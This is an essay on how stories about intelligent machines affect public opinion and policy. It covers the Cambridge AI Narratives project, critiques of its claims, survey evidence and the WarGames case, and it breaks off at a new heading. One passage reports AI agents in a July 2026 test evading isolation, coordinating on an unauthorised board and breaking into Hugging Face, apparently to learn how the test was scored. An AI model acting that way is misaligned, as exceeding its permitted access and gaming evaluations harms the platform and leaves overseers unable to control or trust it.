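# AI narratives: how stories about intelligent machines affect public opinion and policy

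## The AI Narratives project and its argument

AI narratives are the fictional and non-fictional stories that a culture tells about intelligent machines, from myths, novels and films to newspaper articles, advertisements and scientists' predictions. Literary scholars had written about robots and automata for decades before a group in Cambridge began to study the practical effects of such stories in 2017. The group argued that these stories influence what the public expects of artificial intelligence (AI), how governments regulate it and which research receives funding.

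The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a University of Cambridge research centre funded by the Leverhulme Trust, ran the AI Narratives project with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, directed the Centre. Kanta Dihal, a postdoctoral researcher, coordinated the project, and Sarah Dillon, a literature scholar, led the Centre's programme on narratives and justice. The project grew out of questions raised by a public dialogue the Royal Society had recently held on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples. AI arrives "pre-loaded with meaning", in the Centre's words, because people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build one.

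Four workshops in Cambridge and London brought together more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars, anthropologists, journalists and politicians. The first, on 16 May 2017, covered which stories prevail and where they come from. At the second, two weeks later, scientists who had lived through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and climate change compared their experiences. The third, in July 2017, was about how stories influence the technology itself. At the fourth, on 3 May 2018, broadcasters, artists and science communicators discussed how to respond. The Royal Society announced the resulting report on 11 December 2018 in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*.

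That report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, covers the English-speaking West, chiefly the United Kingdom. It is a write-up of workshop discussions, and the team warned that it was not a systematic review of the research. Many of its claims about the effects of stories are therefore the participants' considered opinions.

### What counts as an AI narrative

The team followed the literary theorist Mieke Bal in defining a narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that 'tell a story'". The 2018 report defines an AI narrative as any such portrayal of a machine to which people ascribe intelligence, whether they call it a robot, an android or an automaton. The definition also covers human-machine hybrids, and it includes both real and imagined machines, in fiction and nonfiction.

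Three examples show the range of AI narratives. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has made himself attendants of gold who look like young women and possess understanding, speech and strength. They qualify because they are made things with minds, even though Homer had no concept of a computer. The Terminator, the killer robot of a film series that began in 1984, is a more obvious example. It appears in nonfictional narratives as well as fictional ones, because British news media regularly print its picture beside factual articles on AI safety. The third example is an advertisement for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in which a mother sets up the device to advise the father on parenting before she leaves him alone with their child. The family is fictional but the product is real, and the team cited the advertisement as an example of how marketing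 a real product can perpetuate the stereotype of the nuclear family.

A definition this wide lets a historian follow one motif, the obedient artificial servant, from the myths of Hephaestus to today's voice assistants. It is less useful for testing whether AI narratives change opinion. Nearly everything the public hears about AI falls under it, including sober news reports, so the claim that narratives shape opinion comes close to meaning that people learn about AI from what they see and hear. To be informative, the claim must specify which stories shape which beliefs.

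### The book *AI Narratives*

Cave, Dihal and Dillon edited *AI Narratives* (2020), a scholarly book that came out of the workshops. Its sixteen chapters cover the period from Homer to the present and are again limited to the English-speaking West and its antecedents. The seven chapters of the first part, "Antiquity to Modernity", each cover one period, from antiquity to modernism. The nine chapters of the second part cover themes such as slavery, parenthood, sex robots and the hope of uploading a mind to a computer.

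In the opening chapter, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas sort Homer's machines by how much mind they have. According to Henrickson's (2020) review of the book, they look closely at the self-sailing ships of the *Odyssey*, which find their way without a helmsman but draw their knowledge from human minds. The golden attendants rank higher but exist only to serve. Liveley and Thomas conclude that the ancients already thought of such machines as artificial slaves, ranked above an oar and below a human being.

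Dihal's own chapter, "Enslaved Minds", applies that conclusion to the modern period. The machine that rises against its makers has been a standard plot since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". Dihal reads the plot through the history of slavery. A being with a mind has good reason to resist being treated as a tool, and audiences understand this because people have treated other people the same way. On this reading, the uprising story "is not about the technology itself". Yet the 2018 report from the project Dihal helped lead treats the same story as a source of mistaken beliefs about technology.

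Henrickson praised the book's historical range but found two gaps. The book covers little non-fiction, and it measures machines against humans throughout, so machine intelligence of a quite different kind hardly appears. Cave's chapter, an exception to the first complaint, examines factual books that promote mind-uploading and finds them more one-sided than the novels on the subject, so choosing non-fiction over fiction does not guarantee an accurate picture of AI.

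### Four hopes and four fears

The project's best-known product is the classification in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Fear | How the hope leads to the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people to live far longer | Inhumanity | People alter themselves so much that they lose their identity |
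| Ease: machines take over the work | Obsolescence | People who need not work find that nobody needs them |
| Gratification: AI supplies pleasure and company | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising | The machines turn that power on their owners |

Each hope follows from the one before. A person wants first to stay alive, then to have free time, then to enjoy it, and finally to protect this way of life from enemies.

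Cave and Dihal argue that whether an intelligent machine inspires hope or fear depends on whether people control it. Gabriel Recchia, who wrote the book's last chapter, found some support for this in an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitle files. Control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Participants in the Royal Society's public dialogue had raised the same concern.

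*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) offers a reason why the hope for intelligent machines contains its own fear. To be a perfect servant or soldier, a machine needs intellect and the ability to act for itself, but these qualities would also enable it to refuse orders. People want machines "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", and the more capable a machine is, the harder it becomes to keep it subordinate.

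This explanation suits dominance and uprising very well, but gratification and alienation less well. In *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal described the hope of gratification as a perfect friend, "there to listen whenever we need". If a lonely man acquires one, he will usually find an evening with it easier than an evening with his human friends, who are sometimes tired or busy and expect him to listen in return. He calls them less often, and they do not call him either, perhaps because they have artificial friends of their own. After some years he still enjoys the artificial friend's company but has no human friends, which is the fear that Cave and Dihal call alienation.

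The machine in this story has never disobeyed and has no aims of its own, and its owner could switch it off at any time. If anyone has lost control, it is the man over his own habits, or a society over the combined effect of many private choices. The scheme therefore uses "control" to mean both command over a machine and command over what its use does to people. The step from hope to fear also assumes that artificial company replaces human company rather than adding to it, and no collection of stories can settle whether that is true.

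### The argument in four premises

The 2018 report does not number its claims, but its case for taking stories seriously comes down to four.

1. Most people know little about AI at first hand, so they draw on stories.
2. The prevalent stories favour human bodies and extreme outcomes, and they have a narrow set of authors and characters.
3. They therefore create false hopes and false fears.
4. False hopes and fears distort public debate, regulation and research funding.

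The first premise came from the public dialogues, in which people knew some applications of AI but little about the technology behind them. This premise is weaker now than it was in 2018, because more than a billion people use AI in late 2026 and can draw on their own experience as well as on films. Still, talking to a chatbot teaches a person little about how it works or what it may do in ten years.

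The team supported the second premise with examples and causes. Storytellers give intelligent machines human bodies because humans are the most intelligent beings they know, because the machines usually do human jobs, and because film needs actors. Stories go to extremes partly because a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble past successes, and women and people of colour have had less access to the training and funds that film-making requires. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* and the *Culture* novels of Iain M. Banks are exceptions that imagine intelligence spread through a whole society, with no single body, but they are much less famous than the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky, who works on AI risk, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out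 about our work had a Terminator in it".

The fourth premise describes several routes to harm. Inflated hopes can produce an investment bubble, and when it bursts the public loses confidence in the whole field. Funding may go to the research that the stories have made prominent and away from other work. Lawmakers may respond to a misleading story because voters believe it or because they believe it themselves; a committee of the House of Lords had complained in April 2018 about the gap between popular images of AI and the reality. The team thought that exaggerated fear leads to too much regulation or to rules for dangers that never arrive, and that exaggerated hope leads to too little regulation. Together, these predictions cover almost any policy a government might adopt. No outcome could count against them without an independent measure of the right amount of regulation, which the report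 does not provide.

### Lessons from nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

The team relied on comparisons with other technologies, such as nuclear power, rather than on measurements. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Progress fell short of expectations and upset the plans of investors and governments, and critics still quoted the phrase decades later as an example of hype. The mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave the public a lasting image of what the technology could do, and some workshop participants thought the resulting dread had helped because it pushed engineers and researchers to build safety into their working culture. The 2018 report therefore lists early attention to safety as a possible benefit of extreme fear. This creates a difficulty for the fourth premise, because a false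 fear is not necessarily harmful if exaggerated fear can make a technology safer.

In the dispute over GM crops, supporters spoke of rice enriched with vitamin A and plants that could survive drought. Opponents asked who owned the seeds and who would profit, and the crops became a "lightning rod" for wider anger about multinational companies and the legacy of colonialism. The team concluded that such concerns can pull debate away from a technology's actual risks and benefits. But one could equally conclude that they belong in the debate, because a more accurate story about plant genetics would not have answered the questions about ownership and profit. The report notes that AI also provokes fears of control by a few powerful corporations or nations.

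The participants drew lessons about communication from climate change. Scientists use terms such as "uncertainty" and "low confidence" in a technical sense, but other people understand them differently. Dangers that lie decades ahead also leave many listeners feeling powerless or indifferent. AI has effects in the near term as well as decades ahead.

These cases are suggestive evidence at best. They record the experiences of individual scientists and deal with non-fictional narratives, and the workshop did not compare them with a country or technology that had different stories. Nuclear power also had real accidents, at Windscale in 1957, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, so nobody can tell from this history how much of the public's fear came from stories and how much from the accidents.

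The team proposed modest remedies and thought that nobody could or should control public narratives. It recommended that scientists state how confident they are and offer several credible scenarios instead of one prediction. Writers and illustrators might look for models of intelligence other than the human body, such as an ant colony or a business firm, or depict everyday uses of AI. Funders could support authors from under-represented groups, and public bodies could hold more dialogues like the Royal Society's, in which researchers and a cross-section of the public talk at length. After the GM dispute, audiences might reasonably want to know that DeepMind, Google's AI company, helped pay for two of the existing efforts, the Royal Society's lecture series and a set of citizens' juries.

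### How far off are the machines in the stories?

The third premise depends on a judgement about technology, because a fear is false only if the danger is unreal or very remote. The 2018 report made that judgement firmly, stating that most narratives concerned either a very small part of current AI research or things "decades if not centuries away", and that human-like AI might never be possible. Other experts agreed for some years afterwards. Almost all of the researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, belonged to fiction.

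As of December 2026, much of this has turned out to be wrong. AI systems converse fluently on almost any subject and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved using AI in November 2026. Eight years after the report, AI outperforms human experts in some fields, as it often does in the stories.

Robot bodies have lagged behind. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This is useful work, but it is far from what the androids in *Westworld* can do. The hope that AI will let people live forever also remains unfulfilled.

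Loss of control is the most instructive case. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that some 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Henrickson reports that Recchia, in his chapter of *AI Narratives*, had already contrasted the malfunctions and rebellions through which AI escapes control on screen with real cases, where it tends to do so by following its instructions too literally. For example, one system whose task was to keep a pancake in the air flung it as high as it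 could. The agents of July 2026 were far more capable than that system, but their reported motive makes them more like it than like Skynet, the military network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The third premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. The popular stories mislead people about what advanced AI looks like and why it might do harm, but they were, by accident, a better guide than the report to how soon it might come. This also affects the fourth premise, since a government that began preparing in 2018 for AI agents beyond their developers' control would not have wasted its time. The team's advice to present several credible scenarios was sounder than its timetable.

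### Hermann's objection

Isabella Hermann, a researcher on science fiction, questions whether one should compare stories with technology in this way. She first raised the point in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020) and argued it fully in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021). Science fiction tells dramas to a human audience, she explains, and a drama needs conflict and characters with desires. Screenwriters therefore give a machine a will of its own and often an actor's face, regardless of what engineers can build at the time. The needs of the plot determine the technology, so a viewer who treats it as a forecast is misreading a dramatic device.

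The same figures are informative when read as metaphors. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, stands for anyone who seeks acceptance as an equal. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can represent an organisation that blames human error because it cannot admit its own faults. *Ex Machina*, in which a programmer tests a female robot that its male inventor keeps locked up, is about the treatment of women in a male-run industry.

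Cave and Dihal had written that narratives about intelligent machines "should broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Hermann accepts this for science communication but rejects it for fiction, where it would impoverish the genre and give novelists a duty that belongs to scientists and politicians. One of her examples of bad science communication is *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary that Cave and Dihal's own Leverhulme Centre made with the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion. It illustrates the question of machine consciousness with a child actor playing an AI that tries to talk its way out of a laboratory. The 2018 report had recommended using familiar stories to interest people in real research, but Hermann's example shows how easily the story can take the place of the research.

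She accepts that literal readings of stories distort the public's picture of AI. She therefore agrees with most of the third premise, but blames the reader rather than the writer. Her view of fiction is close to that of Dihal, whose chapter on slavery also treats the robot revolt as a story about people.

Her case includes a claim about the world and a claim about evidence, which need to be judged separately in 2026. The first is that the real risks lie in what governments and companies do to people with AI, such as scoring, surveillance and discrimination, and that talk of autonomous machines distracts from them. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against the idea that such talk is a distraction, but it doesn't make surveillance less serious. Her claim about evidence still holds. *The Terminator* was no reason to expect dangerous AI in 1984, and later events have not made it one, because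 its makers chose a killer robot to make a good film.

Some people with influence over AI nevertheless read science fiction literally. In *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026) quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in support of the idea that AI is what people have always wanted: "Sci-Fi has been talking about this for a very long time." They observe that Altman treats the machine in the story as a predicted future and leaves out the social criticism. Hermann's preferred way of reading comes naturally to those who know the conventions of science fiction, its "native speakers", but a film that sells tens of millions of tickets also reaches a great many people who don't know them.

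## Do the stories shape what the public believes?

Hermann and the Cambridge group disagree about who is to blame for literal readings of science fiction, but both assume that the stories affect what people believe about AI. That assumption combines three claims: people know the stories, they draw on them when they think or talk about AI, and the stories change what they believe or want. A woman who has seen *The Terminator* may mention it whenever a friend brings up AI and still hold the opinion she would have held without it. The first two claims are true of her, but the third is not. Showing that people know or quote the films therefore does not show that the films have persuaded anyone.

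### Knowing the stories

Cave and colleagues tested the first claim in an online survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, published in 2019. Those who had heard of AI read eight one-sentence statements, one for each of the four hopes and four fears. The statement for uprising, for example, was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Respondents said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation. They then rated how concerned or excited it made them and how likely it was to come true, each on a ten-point scale. The percentages below count only the three scores at each end of a scale.

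| Narrative | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

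Even the best-known ideas were familiar to only about half the respondents. Familiarity had almost no relation to worry. Far fewer people had heard of alienation than of obsolescence, yet the two caused equal concern, and ease was very familiar but the least worrying of the eight. Alienation and obsolescence may have tied partly because the statement for obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs. The team acknowledged that this overlap was an oversight.

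The four best-known ideas were also the four that most people expected to come true. Repetition may have made these ideas credible, or people may talk most about ideas that already seem plausible. The wording of the statements also matters, because some of the less familiar ones described extremes, such as living forever.

Before reading about the eight ideas, 622 respondents explained how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of them mentioned robots, while 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking or learning. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, so the answers offer little evidence that the robots came from films. At the end of the survey, 61.8 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and their answers were unrelated to which of the eight ideas they knew. Many said that nobody would consult them. The team did not measure whether stories had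 influenced anyone, so its figures do not explain why people knew or felt what they did.

The British survey predates ChatGPT, and the most recent polls are American. The two publics may have similar views, as GovAI's 2025 review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI?*, concluded that both may be more concerned than optimistic. In September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

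In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that used random samples but asked different questions, because answers depend on wording. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

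That last question names the danger, so people may say it worries them even if they hadn't thought of it themselves. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 Americans in March 2020 an open question about what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 56 people, about 3 per cent, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. AI has advanced so much since then that wording cannot explain the whole difference, but a poll question that describes a film's plot is poor evidence that people already had the film in mind.

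### Drawing on the stories

How often people mention science fiction depends heavily on what they are asked to do. About 2 per cent of the British respondents mentioned it when asked to describe AI, compared with 11 per cent of the Americans who told Brewer and colleagues their first thought about AI. The share was far higher in long conversations about the future.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. They interviewed 30 of them in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. The students described the worst and best futures with AI and robots they could imagine, however improbable, and said separately what they expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I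 am influenced by it." Eight students said the genre had not influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it.

The students easily imagined terrible futures, such as civil war between humans and robots, machine dictatorships, and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third of them sometimes just named a film and assumed that the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were either brief and vague, with better health care and more security, or close to the present, with voice-controlled houses and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. They attribute it to popular films offering many detailed plots in which AI ruins society and hardly any in which it improves society.

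The gap did not carry over into what the students expected. People can evidently use a story to think about a subject without believing the story. Most of the students thought the films greatly exaggerated a real problem, and they placed the catastrophes 100 or 200 years away. They considered moderately helpful AI more achievable. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

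It is less clear whether films caused the gap. Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever the subject, and one student observed that a world in which everyone is satisfied has less potential for drama. Asking the same students for the best and worst future of medicine, or of their own city, would help show whether the gap comes from a lack of AI stories or from the general difficulty of describing a utopia. The sample was also only 60 students in one city, which is not enough to show how common the gap is.

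The second group of students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought a chatbot's fluency made the films more believable, while others said using one showed them how much the films exaggerated. News coverage had also changed between the two rounds of interviews, so first-hand use may not be the only cause. Still, the shift is what one would expect from the first premise of the 2018 report, that people turn to stories because they lack experience with AI.

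Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real dangers because they resemble the plots of films. If so, *The Terminator* would make the public too calm, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about it. The researchers inferred this from the few students who had become more favourable to AI because the films were one-sided, and they did not test it. A simple, direct test would be to have two groups read the same report of AI agents evading their developers' control, with a comparison to a film added for only one group. Given the Quinnipiac figure, dismissal is probably not the majority reaction in the United States.

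### Labels, wording and warnings

To find out whether a story changes people's opinions, researchers need to choose at random who encounters it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, did this in a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, published in 2018, which they summarise in Good Authority. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public.

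Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some people read the phrase "killer robots" and others read a neutral term for the weapons. Half said which science-fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, while the other half answered in the reverse order. Answering the film questions first primed people by bringing science fiction to mind. Neither the label nor the priming had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the label made no difference to support for a ban, and concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people.

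The exception was a small group of devoted science-fiction viewers. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if they had answered the film questions first. The devoted viewers chose to watch science fiction, so they may have disliked the weapons for some other reason. The effect of answering the film questions first is better evidence of cause and effect because the question order was random, though it rests on few people.

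Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, agreed with Carpenter that the public opposes autonomous weapons in principle, but reported that support rose when a survey presented the weapons as more necessary.

A much later experiment on AI in general produced a similar contrast. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human-like wording. For example, one stated that nobody understands how the models "think", where its counterpart referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame for harm, whether humans might lose control, whether AI will replace workers, how well safety tests work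 and whether AI is good for society. The wording made little or no difference on almost every measure.

Another 97 people, bringing the total to 815, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data fitted a change in their view of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change. The result was inconclusive for the belief that humans might lose control of AI, although such articles might have been expected to shift that belief most. The team compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so these findings are less reliable than the comparison of wordings.

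### Does doom distract?

Critics often object to extreme stories about AI because they draw attention away from other issues, not because of the fear itself. Interviewees in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence distract from pressing present problems, and Hermann makes a similar complaint. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

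Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read warnings that AI could destroy humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third read about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

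The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. If such headlines distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

One result did fit the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the large number of hypotheses, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result. The difference there was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People in that experiment also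 thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make readers worry less about other dangers. They are weaker evidence about politics. A respondent who rates each danger separately can call all of them serious, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. One danger could therefore still crowd out others in parliamentary debate and news coverage, even if no individual reader became less concerned.

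These experiments also didn't test the kinds of stories that most worried the Cambridge group. Hoes and Gilardi used news items, Hou and colleagues used factual articles, and Young and Carpenter used a phrase and some questions about films. No participant watched a film or read a novel. An experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), which Brewer and colleagues describe, came a little closer by combining messages about AI with pictures. Support for AI was lowest among people who received a message about catastrophic dangers with a picture of a menacing machine such as Skynet, and highest among those who received a message about social progress with a picture of a helpful robot. A newspaper that prints a picture of the Terminator beside a warning about AI may therefore strengthen the warning, even if the picture would have little effect alone.

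### Viewing habits and opinion

Surveys of what people watch in ordinary life cover real films, but they don't randomly assign people to watch them. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later, in September and October 2020. This let them test whether people's viewing habits in March predicted changes in their support for AI.

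Watching science fiction did not by itself shape people's opinions of AI, but following technology news did. People who followed it almost daily became about 0.3 points more favourable, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely did. Most coverage at the time was positive, with 55 per cent of stories presenting AI as social progress and 33 per cent as a danger out of control. Watching science fiction was associated with growing support among people who followed technology news and falling support among people who often discussed technology, but all such combinations of habits together explained less than one per cent of the variation in opinion.

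The first round of interviews also suggests that people can draw on a story without being persuaded by it. After the researchers allowed for background and media habits, people who mentioned a science-fiction work were neither more nor less favourable to AI than others. Those who spoke of AI as an uncontrollable or catastrophic force were less favourable, but frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to speak of it that way.

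People can even be enthusiastic about a technology that fiction makes frightening. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, frequent science-fiction viewers were more supportive than others of technology for uploading human minds to computers. Yet the television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds as prisoners and torture victims as well as happy lovers. Perhaps even a grim story makes a technology seem exciting, or perhaps people who already like such ideas choose to watch science fiction. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

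### A lifetime of stories

People who believe that stories matter can object that all these studies are too brief. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, but people encounter intelligent machines in fiction from childhood. The control groups grew up with the same films, so the experiments measure the effect of one more reminder. Hou and colleagues similarly qualify their own result, noting that human-like wording might have an effect through gradual, continued exposure. Stories might also affect what people can imagine more than what they say they support, in which case questions about support would miss the effect.

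This reply is reasonable, but it is very hard to test. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up without robot films. Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers is unreliable because people choose what they watch and because, as the Budapest interviews showed, the plots also reach people who never see the films. Countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the stories. And if any exposure that has no effect is counted as too short, no result can weigh against the claim.

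The timing of changes in opinion offers a partial check on whether stories cause them. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Gallup (2026), by contrast, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Films that people had known for decades cannot by themselves explain the 14-point rise Pew found in a single year, since *The Terminator* was as familiar in 2022 as in 2023. The news did change, however. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and in May 2023 leading scientists and company heads publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction.

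The old stories may still have affected how people understood the new events, as they did for the students who thought ChatGPT's fluency meant the films might be right. To test this, researchers would have to record what people watch before an important AI system appears, then compare how viewers and non-viewers react to it. Brewer and colleagues had a suitable design, but both rounds of their interviews took place in 2020, more than two years before most of the public had a chatbot to react to.

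## Do the stories shape policy and AI research?

The 2018 report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre allowed that stories could affect policy by changing public opinion or by changing officials' own beliefs. The effect through public opinion looks weak, because researchers have found that fiction has little effect on opinion, although officials may still act on what they suppose the public believes. A story that doesn't move most of the public could still matter a great deal if it influences one person with enough power, such as a president.

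### A test for influence

To show that a film influenced a policy decision, a historian would need evidence that the film came before the decision, that the people deciding noticed it, and that without it they would have acted differently, later or not at all. Suppose a minister watches a film about a rogue computer on Sunday and on Monday signs a computer-safety bill that civil servants drafted in the spring. A journalist may well connect the two events, but the minister would have signed the bill anyway. Dates and diaries can often establish the order of events and who saw what. It is much harder to establish what would have happened without the film, though early drafts and participants' memories help.

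An official document can mention a story that had no effect on policy. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an article about the AI Narratives project, Dihal called it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules for robots in his fiction, and pointed out that Asimov's plots depend on the laws going wrong. But an official may cite a fictional rule to reject it, so the reference alone does not show that the Navy designed anything differently.

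### *WarGames* and computer security

The best-documented case began with *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war. It opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day, according to the Reagan Library's list of films he saw.

In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) used interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. The next Wednesday, Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes, described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think".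 Officials then began a series of studies, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

Government files are consistent with this timing. A routing sheet in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) records that a small group met on 29 August 1983 to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. This was twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. The new draft also covered computers, a change that the CIA official who wrote the note considered significant and controversial.

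Neither the note nor the public text of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), mentions the film. The public text gives the rapid spread of electronics and the disappearing distinction between telecommunications and computing as reasons for the new policy. The omission is only weak evidence against the film's influence, since officials would be unlikely to cite a Hollywood film in a national-security directive even if it had prompted them to write one.

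A more serious reason for doubt is that experts were already concerned. Willis Ware, a computer engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had warned in 1967 that networked computers were vulnerable. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who worked out the answer to Reagan's question and became the directive's main author, knew that American spies had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he expected other countries to do the same to the United States. According to the GAO, Congress's auditing office, a House subcommittee also called for revised guidance on information security in April 1984, although by then the administration had been drafting the directive for months.

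The government might therefore have extended its policy to computers within a few years without *WarGames*. The film very probably brought the problem to the president's attention and made officials act sooner. It could do so partly because it was well informed. The screenwriters had consulted Ware, whose warning officials had largely ignored for years. He told them that some officers left a way into the supposedly closed computer so they could work from home at weekends.

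The film had much less influence on what the policy contained. The plot of *WarGames* gave Reagan no guidance on which agency should protect computer systems. NSDD-145 gave that job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and extended it well beyond the agency's own systems. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, which compares a draft with the 1977 directive, had questioned whether a military agency could lawfully take on parts of this role. Congress later passed a law overriding the arrangement.

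New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film "one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy". That is fair, but New America and the Modern War Institute at West Point both rely on Kaplan, so their retellings add no independent evidence. The case is also only partly about AI. The film is an AI narrative because its military computer runs a war game as if the war were real. But Reagan asked about the break-in, and the directive dealt with spies, criminals and terrorists who might get into computers. A film about a hacker and an ordinary computer could have prompted the same question.

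### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

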